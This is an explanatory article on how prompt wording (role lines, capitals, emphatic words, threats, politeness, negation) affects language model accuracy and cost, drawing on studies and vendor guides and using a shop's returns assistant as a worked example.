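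OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggests starting a prompt with one or two sentences on the model's function, context and job. A separate personality section on tone comes next, followed by the goal, success criteria and constraints. The Decoder reported this as a return of role definitions, at a time when prompt writers were arguing over whether such definitions still had any effect in newer models. But the guide uses "role" to mean a job description, and it warns against using personality to make up for unclear goals or missing instructions.

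OpenAI's later guides have no such template. The one for GPT-5.6 advises developers to define what each request authorises the model to do and which actions need approval. It also calls labels such as "friendly" ambiguous and recommends describing the writing choices that produce the desired tone. The same objection applies to "expert", which could mean more detail, more caution or more jargon. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends specifying the outcome and which decisions need the user's input. These guides recommend stating the scope, with or without a role. They concentrate on behaviour seen in particular models, so they don't show that OpenAI has found roles useless.

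The advice conflicts with the experiments when a role consists of praise. OpenAI's general guide recommends an "Identity" section describing the assistant's purpose, style and goals, yet one of its sample prompts begins "You are a world class web developer" and then praises the developer's talents. The guide gives no measurement showing that the praise helps. Anthropic's example of a company chatbot is closer to a job description. It names the assistant, lists the documents to analyse and the teams it serves, and tells it to ask when unsure.

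Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the Wharton report, told Knowledge at Wharton that roles don't really matter for factual work but are "still immensely useful" for shaping other kinds of response. Anthropic makes a similar claim. Much of the apparent dispute comes from mistaking advice about tone and scope for advice about accuracy.

### Two role lines for the returns assistant

Suppose the shop removes two sentences from its system prompt, the opening role and the rule on when to choose HUMAN. It keeps the policy, the order lookup and the reply format, then considers adding one of these lines:

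| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| Praise | You are a world-class support expert. |
| Scope | You decide return requests from customers about their own orders. Choose REFUND or DECLINE only when the returns policy settles the case. Choose HUMAN for everything else. |

The praise line only changes the prompt's wording, while the scope line gives the model a rule it would otherwise have to guess. If the shop compared the two directly, the scope line would probably do better. The shop would then learn that missing information matters, but not whether the praise helps.

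Four prompts can answer both questions: one with neither line, one with praise, one with scope and one with both. If A is the share of correct decisions under each prompt, then:

effect of praise = ½ × [(A_praise − A_neither) + (A_both − A_scope)]

effect of scope = ½ × [(A_scope − A_neither) + (A_both − A_praise)]

Suppose the shares are 78% with neither line, 79% with praise, 93% with scope and 93% with both (the numbers are invented). On average, the praise adds half a percentage point and the scope adds 14.5. Because the shop will want to keep the scope rule either way, the most important difference is between "both" and "scope", which is zero here.

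The test cases have to include some that the policy does not settle:

| Request | Right decision | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|
| A kettle leaks 40 days after delivery, and the customer has opened the box | REFUND | Whether either line helps the model apply the policy |
| A parcel never arrived | HUMAN | Whether the model recognises a gap in the policy |
| A man wants the refund for his sister's order | HUMAN | Whether the model knows whose requests it may decide |

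If "world-class" makes the model more capable, the model should do better on cases like the kettle. The scope line should mainly help with the parcel and the sister's order, so a test set of only kettle-like cases would miss most of that line's value.

The shop also needs to know whether any change comes from the role or just from different wording. To separate the two, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 roles with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*. Results varied more across the roles than across the paraphrases, so the roles had effects beyond ordinary prompt sensitivity. The shop could write several versions of the praise line, such as "You are an outstanding customer service specialist", and see whether they all move the results in the same direction. Running every prompt several times on the same cases would let it compare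 the prompts case by case and measure sampling noise.

Besides correct decisions, the shop should count replies that exceed three sentences, lack a readable decision or promise something the policy does not offer. On the evidence so far, the praise line is unlikely to improve the decisions, and its most likely effect is longer replies that are harder for customers to follow.

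## Whether emphasis, threats and politeness have predictable effects

Suppose the shop finds that its assistant sometimes decides a case without looking up the order. A common response is to use emphatic wording, which makes an instruction more forceful without changing what it asks for. The shop could write the instruction in capitals, add "You MUST", promise the model a tip or threaten to shut it down. The shop could also try saying please.

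### Capital letters

Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, tested whether capitals attract a model's attention. Attention is the mechanism that lets a model take in more from some words than from others as it processes a text. The model gives each word j a score s_j and turns the scores into weights:

weight of word j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

The weights always add up to 1, so extra weight for one word has to come from the others. Suppose a prompt has ten key words with equal scores, so that each has a weight of 0.1. If capitals triple exp(s) for one of them, its weight rises to 3/12, or 0.25, and the other nine fall to about 0.08 each. If the developer then capitalises all ten, each goes back to 0.1. (The numbers are invented, and a real model computes many sets of weights in every layer.)

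To see whether capitals also affected a model's answers, the researchers chose one word in each of 500 neutral sentences. They then asked Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, which single word it had focused on most.

| How the sentence appeared | Answers that named the chosen word |
|---|---|
| Normal sentence | 12.6% |
| Only the chosen word in capitals | 92.6% |
| Only the chosen word with a capital first letter | 59.6% |
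| Whole sentence in capitals | 10.8% |
| Everything in capitals except the chosen word | 9.0% |

A single capitalised word stands out, but capitalising a whole sentence makes no word more prominent than the rest. This is good evidence against writing a whole system prompt in capitals. But the experiment measured focus rather than compliance, and a model can identify MUST as the most prominent word in an instruction without following the instruction. The experiment also relied on the model's report of its own processing, and the model could have answered simply by looking for the odd word out.

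Dillitzer and colleagues also measured accuracy on multiple-choice and reading tests. Capitalising the target raised accuracy by up to 8.95 percentage points on average in models that answer without reasoning first. However, the target was the correct answer, so the capitals worked as a hint that a developer can't give without knowing the answer in advance. Alternating upper and lower case, as in "tArGeT", drew more attention than capitals but lowered accuracy, by almost 14 points in the worst case.

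With these changes, the two text models that reason before answering mostly stayed within half a point of their original accuracy. Capitals may therefore matter less in current commercial models that reason, although the study included none of them. The shop also has less reason to expect an effect because its prompt already capitalises REFUND, DECLINE and HUMAN, so another capitalised word would stand out less.

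### MUST, ALWAYS and NEVER

Both major vendors now advise developers to use absolute words sparingly. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did. Developers who wrote "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because an older model rarely used a tool may find that these models use it too often. Anthropic recommends replacing the phrase with "Use this tool when...". It gives a similar warning about "If in doubt, use [tool]".

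OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 recommends keeping ALWAYS, NEVER, "must" and "only" for invariants, such as safety rules, required output fields and actions that should never happen. For matters of judgement, such as when to search or ask a question, it recommends a decision rule. In the shop's prompt, the final "Decision:" line is an invariant. Looking up an order is closer to a judgement, so a suitable rule might be "Look up the order when the decision depends on its delivery date."

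A simple calculation shows how the same phrase can cure neglect in one model and cause excess in another. Suppose emphasis multiplies the odds of a lookup by seven, where the odds are the probability of a lookup divided by the probability of no lookup:

p_after / (1 − p_after) = 7 × p_before / (1 − p_before)

The starting percentages below are invented too.

| Model and instruction | Looks up the order when necessary | Looks up the order when unnecessary |
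|---|---|---|
| Older model, plain | 70% | 2% |
| Older model, emphatic | 94% | 12.5% |
| Newer model, plain | 97% | 15% |
| Newer model, emphatic | 99.6% | 55% |

The emphasis is worth having on the older model, where useful lookups rise by 24 points and needless ones by about 10. On the newer model, needless lookups rise by 40 points, while useful ones can barely rise because the model already makes nearly all of them. A developer who tests only cases that need the tool would see an improvement on both models and miss the needless lookups. This is one reason to retest emphatic instructions when a prompt moves to a new model.

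The vendors give no measurements for this advice, and they don't follow it strictly. Anthropic's guide includes a sample prompt that tells Claude it "MUST read the file before answering". The emphasis may be justified, since the sample is meant to stop the model from describing code it hasn't read.

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares "never" with "do not". Eleven models had to answer questions in an exact number of words. Across all of them, 40.8% of answers had the right length when the instruction began "Never use more or fewer than", and 39.0% did when it began "Do not use more or fewer than". The largest difference for any one model was 7 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. So "never" had little more effect than "do not" on this task, at least when it wasn't written in capitals.

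### Threats and tips

Much of the hope that emotional pressure improves answers comes from *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), in which Li, Wang and colleagues introduced a technique called EmotionPrompt. They added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to ordinary prompts and reported relative improvements of 8% on one set of language tasks and 115% on tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

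The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the BIG-Bench scores used a scale on which random guessing earns 0, and a small gain on a low score is a large percentage increase. A model that goes from 4 to 8.6 out of 100 has improved by 115% but still does badly. The models were also from 2023 or earlier.

Meincke and colleagues tested the idea on harder questions in *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025), partly because Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. They used 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, and ran each prompt 25 times per question on five models from OpenAI and Google. The added lines included the EmotionPrompt sentence about the user's career, tips of a thousand or a trillion dollars, and threats to punch the model or kick a puppy. On average, threats and tips generally made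 no significant difference to accuracy.

On individual questions, the same additions raised accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 35. Meincke and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell in advance which questions a given line will help. But some of these swings may not be effects of the wording at all. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 25 runs is:

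√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 25) ≈ 0.14

A 36-point gap is about two and a half times that. It would be surprising on one question chosen beforehand, but chance could easily produce a few such gaps among hundreds of questions and several prompts. The first report's swings of more than 60 points, with 100 runs per prompt, are much stronger evidence that wording affects results on individual questions.

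### Politeness and rudeness

In the first Wharton report, saying "please" made almost no difference on average. Dobariya and Kumar (2025) did find an effect of tone in *Mind Your Tone*. They gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, ten times each. A very polite prompt might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for the very polite prompts to 84.8% for the very rude ones.

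A four-point difference on a 50-question test is two questions. The significance tests compared ten runs of the same 50 questions, so they show that the difference was repeatable on those questions but not that it would hold for others. The difference nearly disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a longer paper also called *Mind Your Tone*, reran the same questions on GPT-4o in February 2026. Accuracy was 82.2% for the very polite prompts, 82.6% for the very rude ones and 80.4% for the neutral ones, which now did worst.

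The longer paper also tested four models on 570 questions from 57 subjects, again with ten runs. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy with very polite and very rude prompts differed by no more than 0.2 points. Rudeness lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 78.0% for GPT-5 nano, and from 72.6% to 67.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. So the larger test does not support the idea that rudeness helps.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, reached a similar conclusion with other models. They added polite and rude openings from the first Penn State study to more than 1,400 questions in six subjects. Rudeness significantly reduced accuracy only in some humanities subjects, and only for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout. Gemini 2.0 Flash was comparatively unaffected. When the researchers combined the subjects, most of the differences were no longer significant.

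#### Two tests of threats on the same questions

The 570-question test also included threats, such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The same two researchers reused the questions in a later study of computing costs, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*. The threat in that study was that a wrong answer would get the model's environment "wiped and permanently terminated". Comparing the two studies shows that the effect is unstable.

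| Model | Effect of threats in the accuracy study (points) | Effect of the threat in the cost study (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.0 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |

Each figure is the accuracy with a threat minus the accuracy with the neutral prompt. The direction of the effect reversed for three of the four models, and the largest effect, GPT-5 nano's loss of 11 points, disappeared. The studies also differed in other ways. In the cost study, the system prompt instructed the models to reason step by step, and the neutral prompt had its own opening sentence. But a developer's prompt will also differ from any researcher's, so someone who read only the first study would have no good basis for predicting how a threat would affect accuracy in a new prompt.

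Dobariya and Kumar speculate that tone switches models between modes of reasoning. They suggest that a threat makes Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more, while GPT-5 nano treats it as a possible attack and uses some of its reasoning for safety checks. The cost study is consistent with the explanation for Gemini, because the gain disappeared when the study turned off Gemini's hidden reasoning. It counts against the explanation for GPT-5 nano, which did no worse when the prompt threatened to terminate it.

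#### The effect on computing cost

Providers charge for each token a model writes, so a prompt that leads to longer answers costs more even if the answers are no better. Kumar and Dobariya tested seven tones on four models, with 570 questions and ten runs for each combination. Between the tones with the longest and shortest answers, average length fell by 44.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 23% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 13% for GPT-5 nano. Accuracy varied by no more than 3 points across tones on any model.

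People have taken the 44.3% as an effect of rudeness, but it is the difference between the neutral and polite prompts on one model. It may not be an effect of tone at all, because the openings also asked for different things:

| Tone | What the opening asked for | Average tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Average tokens, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | Careful evaluation of the question | 2,195 | 277 |
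| Very polite | Help with the problem | 1,979 | 286 |
| Neutral | A single letter | 1,222 | 270 |
| Rude | An immediate answer without extra text | 1,652 | 223 |

A model that writes less when asked for a single letter is following an instruction, not necessarily responding to tone. A test of tone alone would have needed polite and rude prompts that requested the same kind of answer. "Please give only the letter, thank you" might save as many tokens as the rude version.

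The results don't follow the order of the tones either. Kumar told Quiroz-Gutierrez, for *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (2026), that rude and threatening language produces shorter responses and polite language longer ones. That holds for some of the models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its longest answers to the threat. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found the opposite with GPT-4, which wrote over 14 more tokens on average when the prompt was not polite. At $12 per million tokens, that adds about $168 per million prompts.

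A developer who wants shorter answers can ask for them without being rude. Rudeness may also breach Anthropic's usage policy, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reports has prohibited sustained cruelty towards its models since November 2026. One stern sentence probably would not count as sustained cruelty, but a system prompt would repeat it in every conversation.

### Positive and negative phrasing

Prompt guides often recommend telling a model what to do instead of what to avoid. Anthropic's example replaces "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs". As in the company's example about ellipses, this changes the request as well as the phrasing, since a plain list without Markdown's formatting symbols would satisfy the first instruction but not the second.

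Zhan and colleagues avoided this problem by using instructions with the same meaning. They wrote 100 short tasks, each with a target length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and collected three answers from each of thirteen models for every task and wording. A program counted all the words in each reply. The researchers left two Gemini models out of the main results because those models hardly ever reached the longer targets under any wording.

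With "Answer using exactly N words", 49.5% of answers had the right length, compared with 28.9% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N", a drop of 20.5 points before rounding. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the first prompt correctly with "Jupiter is the largest planet." but answered the second with "Jupiter is the largest planet here.", which is one word too long.

Two of the negative forms did about as well as the positive one, which suggests that negation alone does not confuse models. The researchers therefore added two positive forms as controls, one with a longer sentence and one that put the number at the end. The table gives each form's difference from "Answer using exactly N words" in the same experiment.

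| Instruction | Positive or negative | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | Negative | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | Negative | −2.6 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | Positive | −6.7 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | Negative | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | Negative | −10.4 |
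| Your answer should have no length other than N words | Negative | −12.2 |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | Negative | −15.2 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | Positive | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | Negative | −20.5 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | Negative | −23.9 |
| Use no word count except N | Negative | −30.5 |

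The positive form with the number at the end lost 18.2 points, nearly as much as the "avoid" form. Zhan and colleagues conclude that negation, length, the position of the number and the scope of the sentence all matter.

The table also suggests a simpler pattern, which the researchers do not discuss. The three forms that contain the phrase "exactly N words" lost the least, the four that contain "N words" without "exactly" came next, and the four that end in a bare number lost the most. Grouping the forms this way fits the results better than grouping them by negation. Perhaps "exactly eight words" is so common in training data that models treat it as a length limit more reliably than they infer one from "no word count except eight". But it is easy to find a pattern in eleven results after seeing them, and the two positive controls come from an experiment with nine models instead of eleven.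 Someone would have to test the pattern on new wordings.

At least one model, Claude Opus 4.8, doesn't fit this pattern. In the experiment with the controls, it got the length right 80.7% of the time with the original instruction and 83.0% with the "avoid" form, but 35.7% with the positive form that ended in the number. In the same experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 49.3% to 5.0% with the "avoid" form.

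Misleading wording is unlikely to explain the losses. Five people read six of the forms and judged whether each required exactly N words. For every form, they agreed that it did at least 90% of the time. They were unanimous about "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet the models still lost 12.2 points with it. All six therefore pass the test for a wording variant reasonably well. The models had little chance to plan, however, because the researchers capped replies at 120 tokens and turned off reasoning for GPT-5.5. A model that can draft an answer and count the words first may be less sensitive to the wording.

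Which wording worked best depended on the task. When models were told to use a given keyword exactly once, average compliance across six models was 77.4% with the positive form, 55.3% with a direct prohibition and 44.3% with "avoid". The models usually failed by leaving the keyword out, as if the instruction had prohibited it. When they were told to return only JSON, a structured data format, "avoid" did best, with 20.6% compliance against 13.1% for the positive form. That gain came almost entirely from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7% to 55%, while DeepSeek Chat fell from about 71% to 62%.

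The test closest to the shop's limit of two or three sentences accepted any answer of 8 to 12 words. Compliance was 89.4% when the instruction was phrased positively, 85.8% when it was a direct prohibition and 80.6% when it used "avoid". Only the drop for "avoid" was statistically significant. The shop's prompt already says "Reply in two or three sentences", which is positive and keeps the number next to the word it counts. If replies run too long, these results give no reason to expect that rewording the sentence as a prohibition would help.

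## Whether newer models or special training remove the problem

Ordinary training does not force a model to treat two prompts with the same meaning as nearly the same input, so a newer model will not necessarily make wording irrelevant.

### Why prompts with the same meaning can give different outputs

Liu and Chu treat a language model as a mathematical function. Its input is h, the vector that the model computes from a prompt, and its output is log π(y | h), the logarithm of the probability that the next token is y. They then apply a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function near a known point with a straight line. If h₀ and h₁ are the vectors for two prompts with the same meaning, then:

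log π(y | h₁) = log π(y | h₀) + ∇ log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀) + remainder

The term beginning with ∇ is the gradient, a vector that points in the direction in which the log probability rises fastest and whose length gives the steepness. The dot stands for the dot product of the gradient and the displacement from h₀ to h₁. The remainder is whatever the straight line misses. If it is small enough to ignore:

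change in log probability ≈ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖ × cos θ

The double bars mean the length of a vector, and θ is the angle between the gradient and the displacement. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so the change cannot be larger than the product of the two lengths, which is Liu and Chu's upper bound on prompt sensitivity.

This ceiling does not stay low in language models, because their internal representations of prompts with the same meaning move apart from layer to layer. Liu and Chu argue that a model can therefore only learn each prompt separately during training. They compare this with ResNet, an image classifier, in which representations of pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network.

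The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Liu and Chu rescaled the image vectors to a length of 1. Two such vectors cannot be more than 2 apart, so the distance of about 70 in Llama 3.2 3B must come from vectors that they did not rescale. Longer vectors can be further apart even when they point in more similar directions. In an invented example, two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60° are 1 apart, while two of length 400 at 10° are about 70 apart. The gradient shrank in the later layers, but the ceiling as a whole rose.

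The inequality gives only a ceiling on the change in log probability. If the displacement is at right angles to the gradient, cos θ is 0 and the log probability hardly changes, however high the ceiling is. The straight-line approximation is reliable only for vectors that are close together, and a distance of 70 may be too far. Even an exact formula for one token's log probability would not show whether another token had replaced it as the model's answer.

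In Liu and Chu's experiments on multiple-choice science questions, two wordings gave Qwen1.5 4B log probabilities for the correct answer that differed by 2.49 on average, which corresponds to a factor of about 12 in probability. They then copied the internal vector from one prompt into the model's processing of the other. Copying it a quarter of the way through the layers cut the difference to 1.66, and doing so three quarters of the way through cut it to 0.73, a factor of about 2. This locates the difference inside the model but does not show why training gave the two prompts different vectors, because overwriting one prompt's vector with the other's would probably bring the outputs closer together whatever had separated them.

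Some of the difference probably comes from the same problem that distorts first-token scoring, since some of the experiment's twelve templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option. This may help explain why, in nine of the eleven models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the correct token's raw score than the question did.

In most of the comparisons, typing errors moved the vectors furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then synonyms. Typing errors can break familiar words into unusual tokens, while replacing a word or two leaves most of a prompt's tokens unchanged.

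### Steadier models

None of the models in that study had more than four billion parameters. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) report in *When Punctuation Matters* that larger models are much less sensitive to layout. They varied layouts much as Sclar and colleagues had, and tested two small open models and two leading models of the time on ten classification and multiple-choice tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Average spread between best and worst layouts (points) |
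|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 |

GPT-4.1 was barely more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but its spread was about a sixth as large. Near-perfect accuracy, which would leave little room for variation, therefore doesn't explain the smaller spread. On some tasks, the spread still reached 8 to 10 points. The harsher changes in *Brittlebench* also lowered accuracy by an average of about 3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 5 points for GPT-5.

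#### Humanity's First Exam

The best recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each containing an original question and three close variants, made by changes such as renaming people, reordering clauses or altering the picture. Every model answered every question six times.

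Kelly and colleagues wanted to know how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model answered version j correctly in cⱼ of its six runs, the family's score is:

family score = Π C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and Π means multiplying the results for the four versions. The measure is strict, since a single wrong answer in a family's 24 runs lowers the score to C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or one third, even though the model was right almost 96% of the time.

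| Model | Correct on one try | Same question right four times | All four versions right four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

These are the five best models, and they average 85.8% on the strictest measure. Most of the drop from about 97% follows arithmetically from requiring all 16 answers to a question to be right. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of error on each answer, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions.

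The middle column helps separate chance from the effect of the variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did almost as well when it had to answer the same question correctly four times as when it answered once, so it rarely changed between right and wrong on an identical prompt. Most of its remaining loss came from versions of a question that it nearly always got wrong, even though it solved the other versions. Across all 18 models in the main results, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the other half came from variation between runs.

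The remaining loss still doesn't measure prompt sensitivity, because the variants can have different correct answers. Counting mugs in a new picture is a new problem, and errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. In families without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strictest measure, with GPT-6.2 Astra at the top. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model from an older group had answered incorrectly, so the failure rates are probably higher than on ordinary requests.

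People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so the models' single-try scores compare well with human performance. The study did not measure how often one person could get all four versions of a question right four times, so it cannot show whether people are more consistent than the models.

In older work, Sclar and colleagues found that a layout that suited one model often did not suit another, but in this study the models tended to fail on the same version of a question. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three versions produced 11 wrong answers in total. A customer request that one model handles wrongly is therefore worth testing on the next model too.

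Newer versions are improving quickly on the strictest measure. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7%, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. Letting a model reason for longer can also help. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.1% at low reasoning effort and 80.5% at high effort. Most of that gain came from mathematics and rule-following tasks, where its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, while its score on visual tasks rose by only 3 points.

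But extra reasoning costs money and does not always help. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 29 reasoning tokens per answer at low effort and 6,616 at high effort. Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both ends of its range, 86.8% with 787 reasoning tokens and 85.8% with 9,852. The shop would need to test several settings on its own cases before paying for the highest one.

### Advice that expires

Before models had a setting for reasoning effort, prompt guides recommended adding "think step by step" to prompts. Meincke and colleagues tested this advice in *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025). Adding the phrase generally improved average performance slightly in models that were not built to reason before answering, but it also made some of their answers less consistent. Models that already reasoned gained little or no accuracy and took longer to answer. The advice was sound at first, but it lost most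 of its value because newer models reason step by step without being asked.

Instructions written for an older model can waste tokens and make a newer model's answers worse. According to OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5.5, older prompts often spell out a procedure because earlier models needed help staying on track. With GPT-5.5, such instructions can add noise, restrict the model's search for a solution or make its answers mechanical. The guide advises against listing every step in order, such as inspecting one thing, then another, then comparing every field and thinking through every exception. It recommends describing the desired result and the conditions for success, and letting the model choose the steps.

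In its guide *Using GPT-5.5*, OpenAI describes the model as "a new model family to tune for, not a drop-in replacement" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI advises developers to start with the smallest prompt that still does what the product promises, then adjust the reasoning effort, reply length, tool descriptions and output format, testing each on representative examples.

OpenAI gives related advice for later models. Its guide to GPT-5.6 recommends leaner prompts, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can make the recommended changes automatically. An automatic rewrite is still a new prompt and needs the same testing as one that a person wrote. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advises checking the instruction files that an agent loads. It also tells developers who use GPT-6 Sol to read its migration guidance before switching to GPT-6.1 Sol, so it does not assume that a minor version update requires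 no other changes.

A developer can start small by leaving out procedures while still stating requirements. The requirements should stay because Yang and colleagues found that models were more likely to stop meeting a requirement after an update if the prompt did not state it. Suppose the shop's prompt had grown to include this instruction for an older model: "First read the request. Then read every rule in the policy. Then compare each rule with the request. Then decide." The shop could try deleting all four sentences. It should keep the final "Decision:" line, because its payment software depends on it, and the rule for choosing HUMAN, because a new model could not infer how the shop wants to handle gaps in the policy.

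Apart from the results for leaner GPT-5.6 prompts, OpenAI's advice includes little measurement of how much an old prompt worsens a new model's results. The experiment with image generators suggests that the loss depends on the task, since old prompts lost about half of the new model's advantage in copying a picture but very little in designing a logo. A developer can check for a loss by running the old prompt and a trimmed one on the new model with the same cases. Pinning a version, which means staying on one fixed release of the model, postpones this work, but only until the provider withdraws that release.

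### Training on many wordings

Developers could try to remove the sensitivity by training a model on many versions of each prompt. For each batch of examples, the training software computes a gradient, which shows how to adjust each of the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the correct answers more likely. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that different wordings of the same examples often require opposite adjustments. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings required opposite adjustments for 57% of the parameters. Ordinary training averages the gradients, so these adjustments partly cancel, which reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth.

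Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, combines the gradients differently:

1. For each wording, discard the smallest 20% of the adjustments.
2. For each parameter, choose the direction with the larger total adjustment.
3. Average only the adjustments that go in that direction.

Suppose three wordings give changes of +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4 to one parameter. An ordinary average is about +0.13. Prompt-TIES chooses the positive direction, because the positive changes total 0.8 and the negative change is only 0.4, and averages the two positive values to get +0.4. A related method, Prompt-DARE, discards changes at random instead of the smallest ones.

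Sadrieh trained four open models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others whose tasks did not appear in training. The main measure of sensitivity was how much the score on a single question varied between wordings, counting only questions the model could solve with at least one wording. On the two small models, with about a billion parameters or fewer, both methods roughly halved this variation but also made one of the models less accurate. The advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh had trained these with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, and suggests that LoRA's updates do not combine cleanly in this way.

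The methods also need more memory, because the software has to store a separate gradient for each wording. Training a model to give consistent answers also does not guarantee accurate ones. On six difficult questions examined closely, the model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every wording for four, but one of those four answers was wrong.

The gap between the best and worst wordings was still 34% of the average score for Llama 3.1 8B and 57% for Llama 3.2 1B. Those figures may overstate how often the models' choice of answer changed, because the score measures how closely the text of an answer matches the expected text. When Sadrieh instead checked which of the permitted answers a model assigned the highest probability, the gaps shrank for all four models. Sadrieh prefers the first measure because a deployed model has to write its own answer. That is a fair reason, but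 the measure doesn't separate wrong answers from unexpected phrasing.

#### Why the best wording differs between questions

Sadrieh also measured how much of the variation a developer could remove by choosing one good wording for every question, by comparing two gaps. The overall gap is the difference in average score between the best and worst wordings for a dataset. The question-level gap is the difference in score between the best and worst wordings for each question, averaged over the questions.

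interaction = 1 − (overall gap / question-level gap)

Suppose one wording gets only the first of two questions right and another gets only the second right. Both wordings score 50%, so the overall gap is 0 and neither is the better choice. The question-level gap is 1, the largest possible, so the interaction is also 1.

The interaction averaged 54% across the models and datasets and was above 70% on some tasks. This agrees with Meincke and colleagues' finding that "please" helped on one question and hurt on another. Erratic changes with no learnable pattern would also produce a high figure, so the result does not show that a developer could learn to match wordings to questions.

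#### Methods that failed on new tasks

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared more established training methods on the same four models. Training on many wordings generally beat training on one. Using a single wording in each batch and changing it between batches improved the worst wording's score most reliably. On Llama 3.2 1B, this raised that score from 0.210 to 0.363 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on Llama 3.1 8B, several of the methods made the worst wording significantly worse. The best schedule is also uncertain, because in Sadrieh's thesis, mixing all the wordings at random gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models.

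Two other methods, PPCL and CoIN, are more elaborate and add a penalty to the training. PPCL penalises a model for giving different answer probabilities to prompts with the same meaning. It produced the closest agreement of any method on new examples of the training tasks for both Llama models. On unseen tasks, however, it gave Llama 3.2 1B the worst agreement of all the methods that train on several wordings. CoIN trains the model to give prompts with the same meaning similar internal vectors. This worked when the prompt came with its answer, as in training, but most of the effect disappeared when the model was given only the prompt, as it is in use.

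Seleznyov and colleagues got similar results when they used LoRA to train eight small open models on examples in many layouts. Average accuracy rose greatly, but the spread between layouts became significantly smaller for only one model, and it grew for another. Adding a consistency penalty lowered accuracy and increased the variation between layouts. When they trained on a general dataset instead of the test tasks, accuracy fell below the models' accuracy before this training, so part of the original gain came from practice at the tasks rather than from the varied layouts.

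### Remedies that leave the model unchanged

The shop rents its model and cannot change how the provider trains it. Seleznyov and colleagues also tested methods that work on a model that has already been trained. They used 52 tasks with ten layouts each and compared each method with an ordinary prompt containing two examples.

| Method | How it works | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Main cost |
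|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Corrects for the model's average preference for each answer | 6 of 8 | Makes errors when some answers really are more common |
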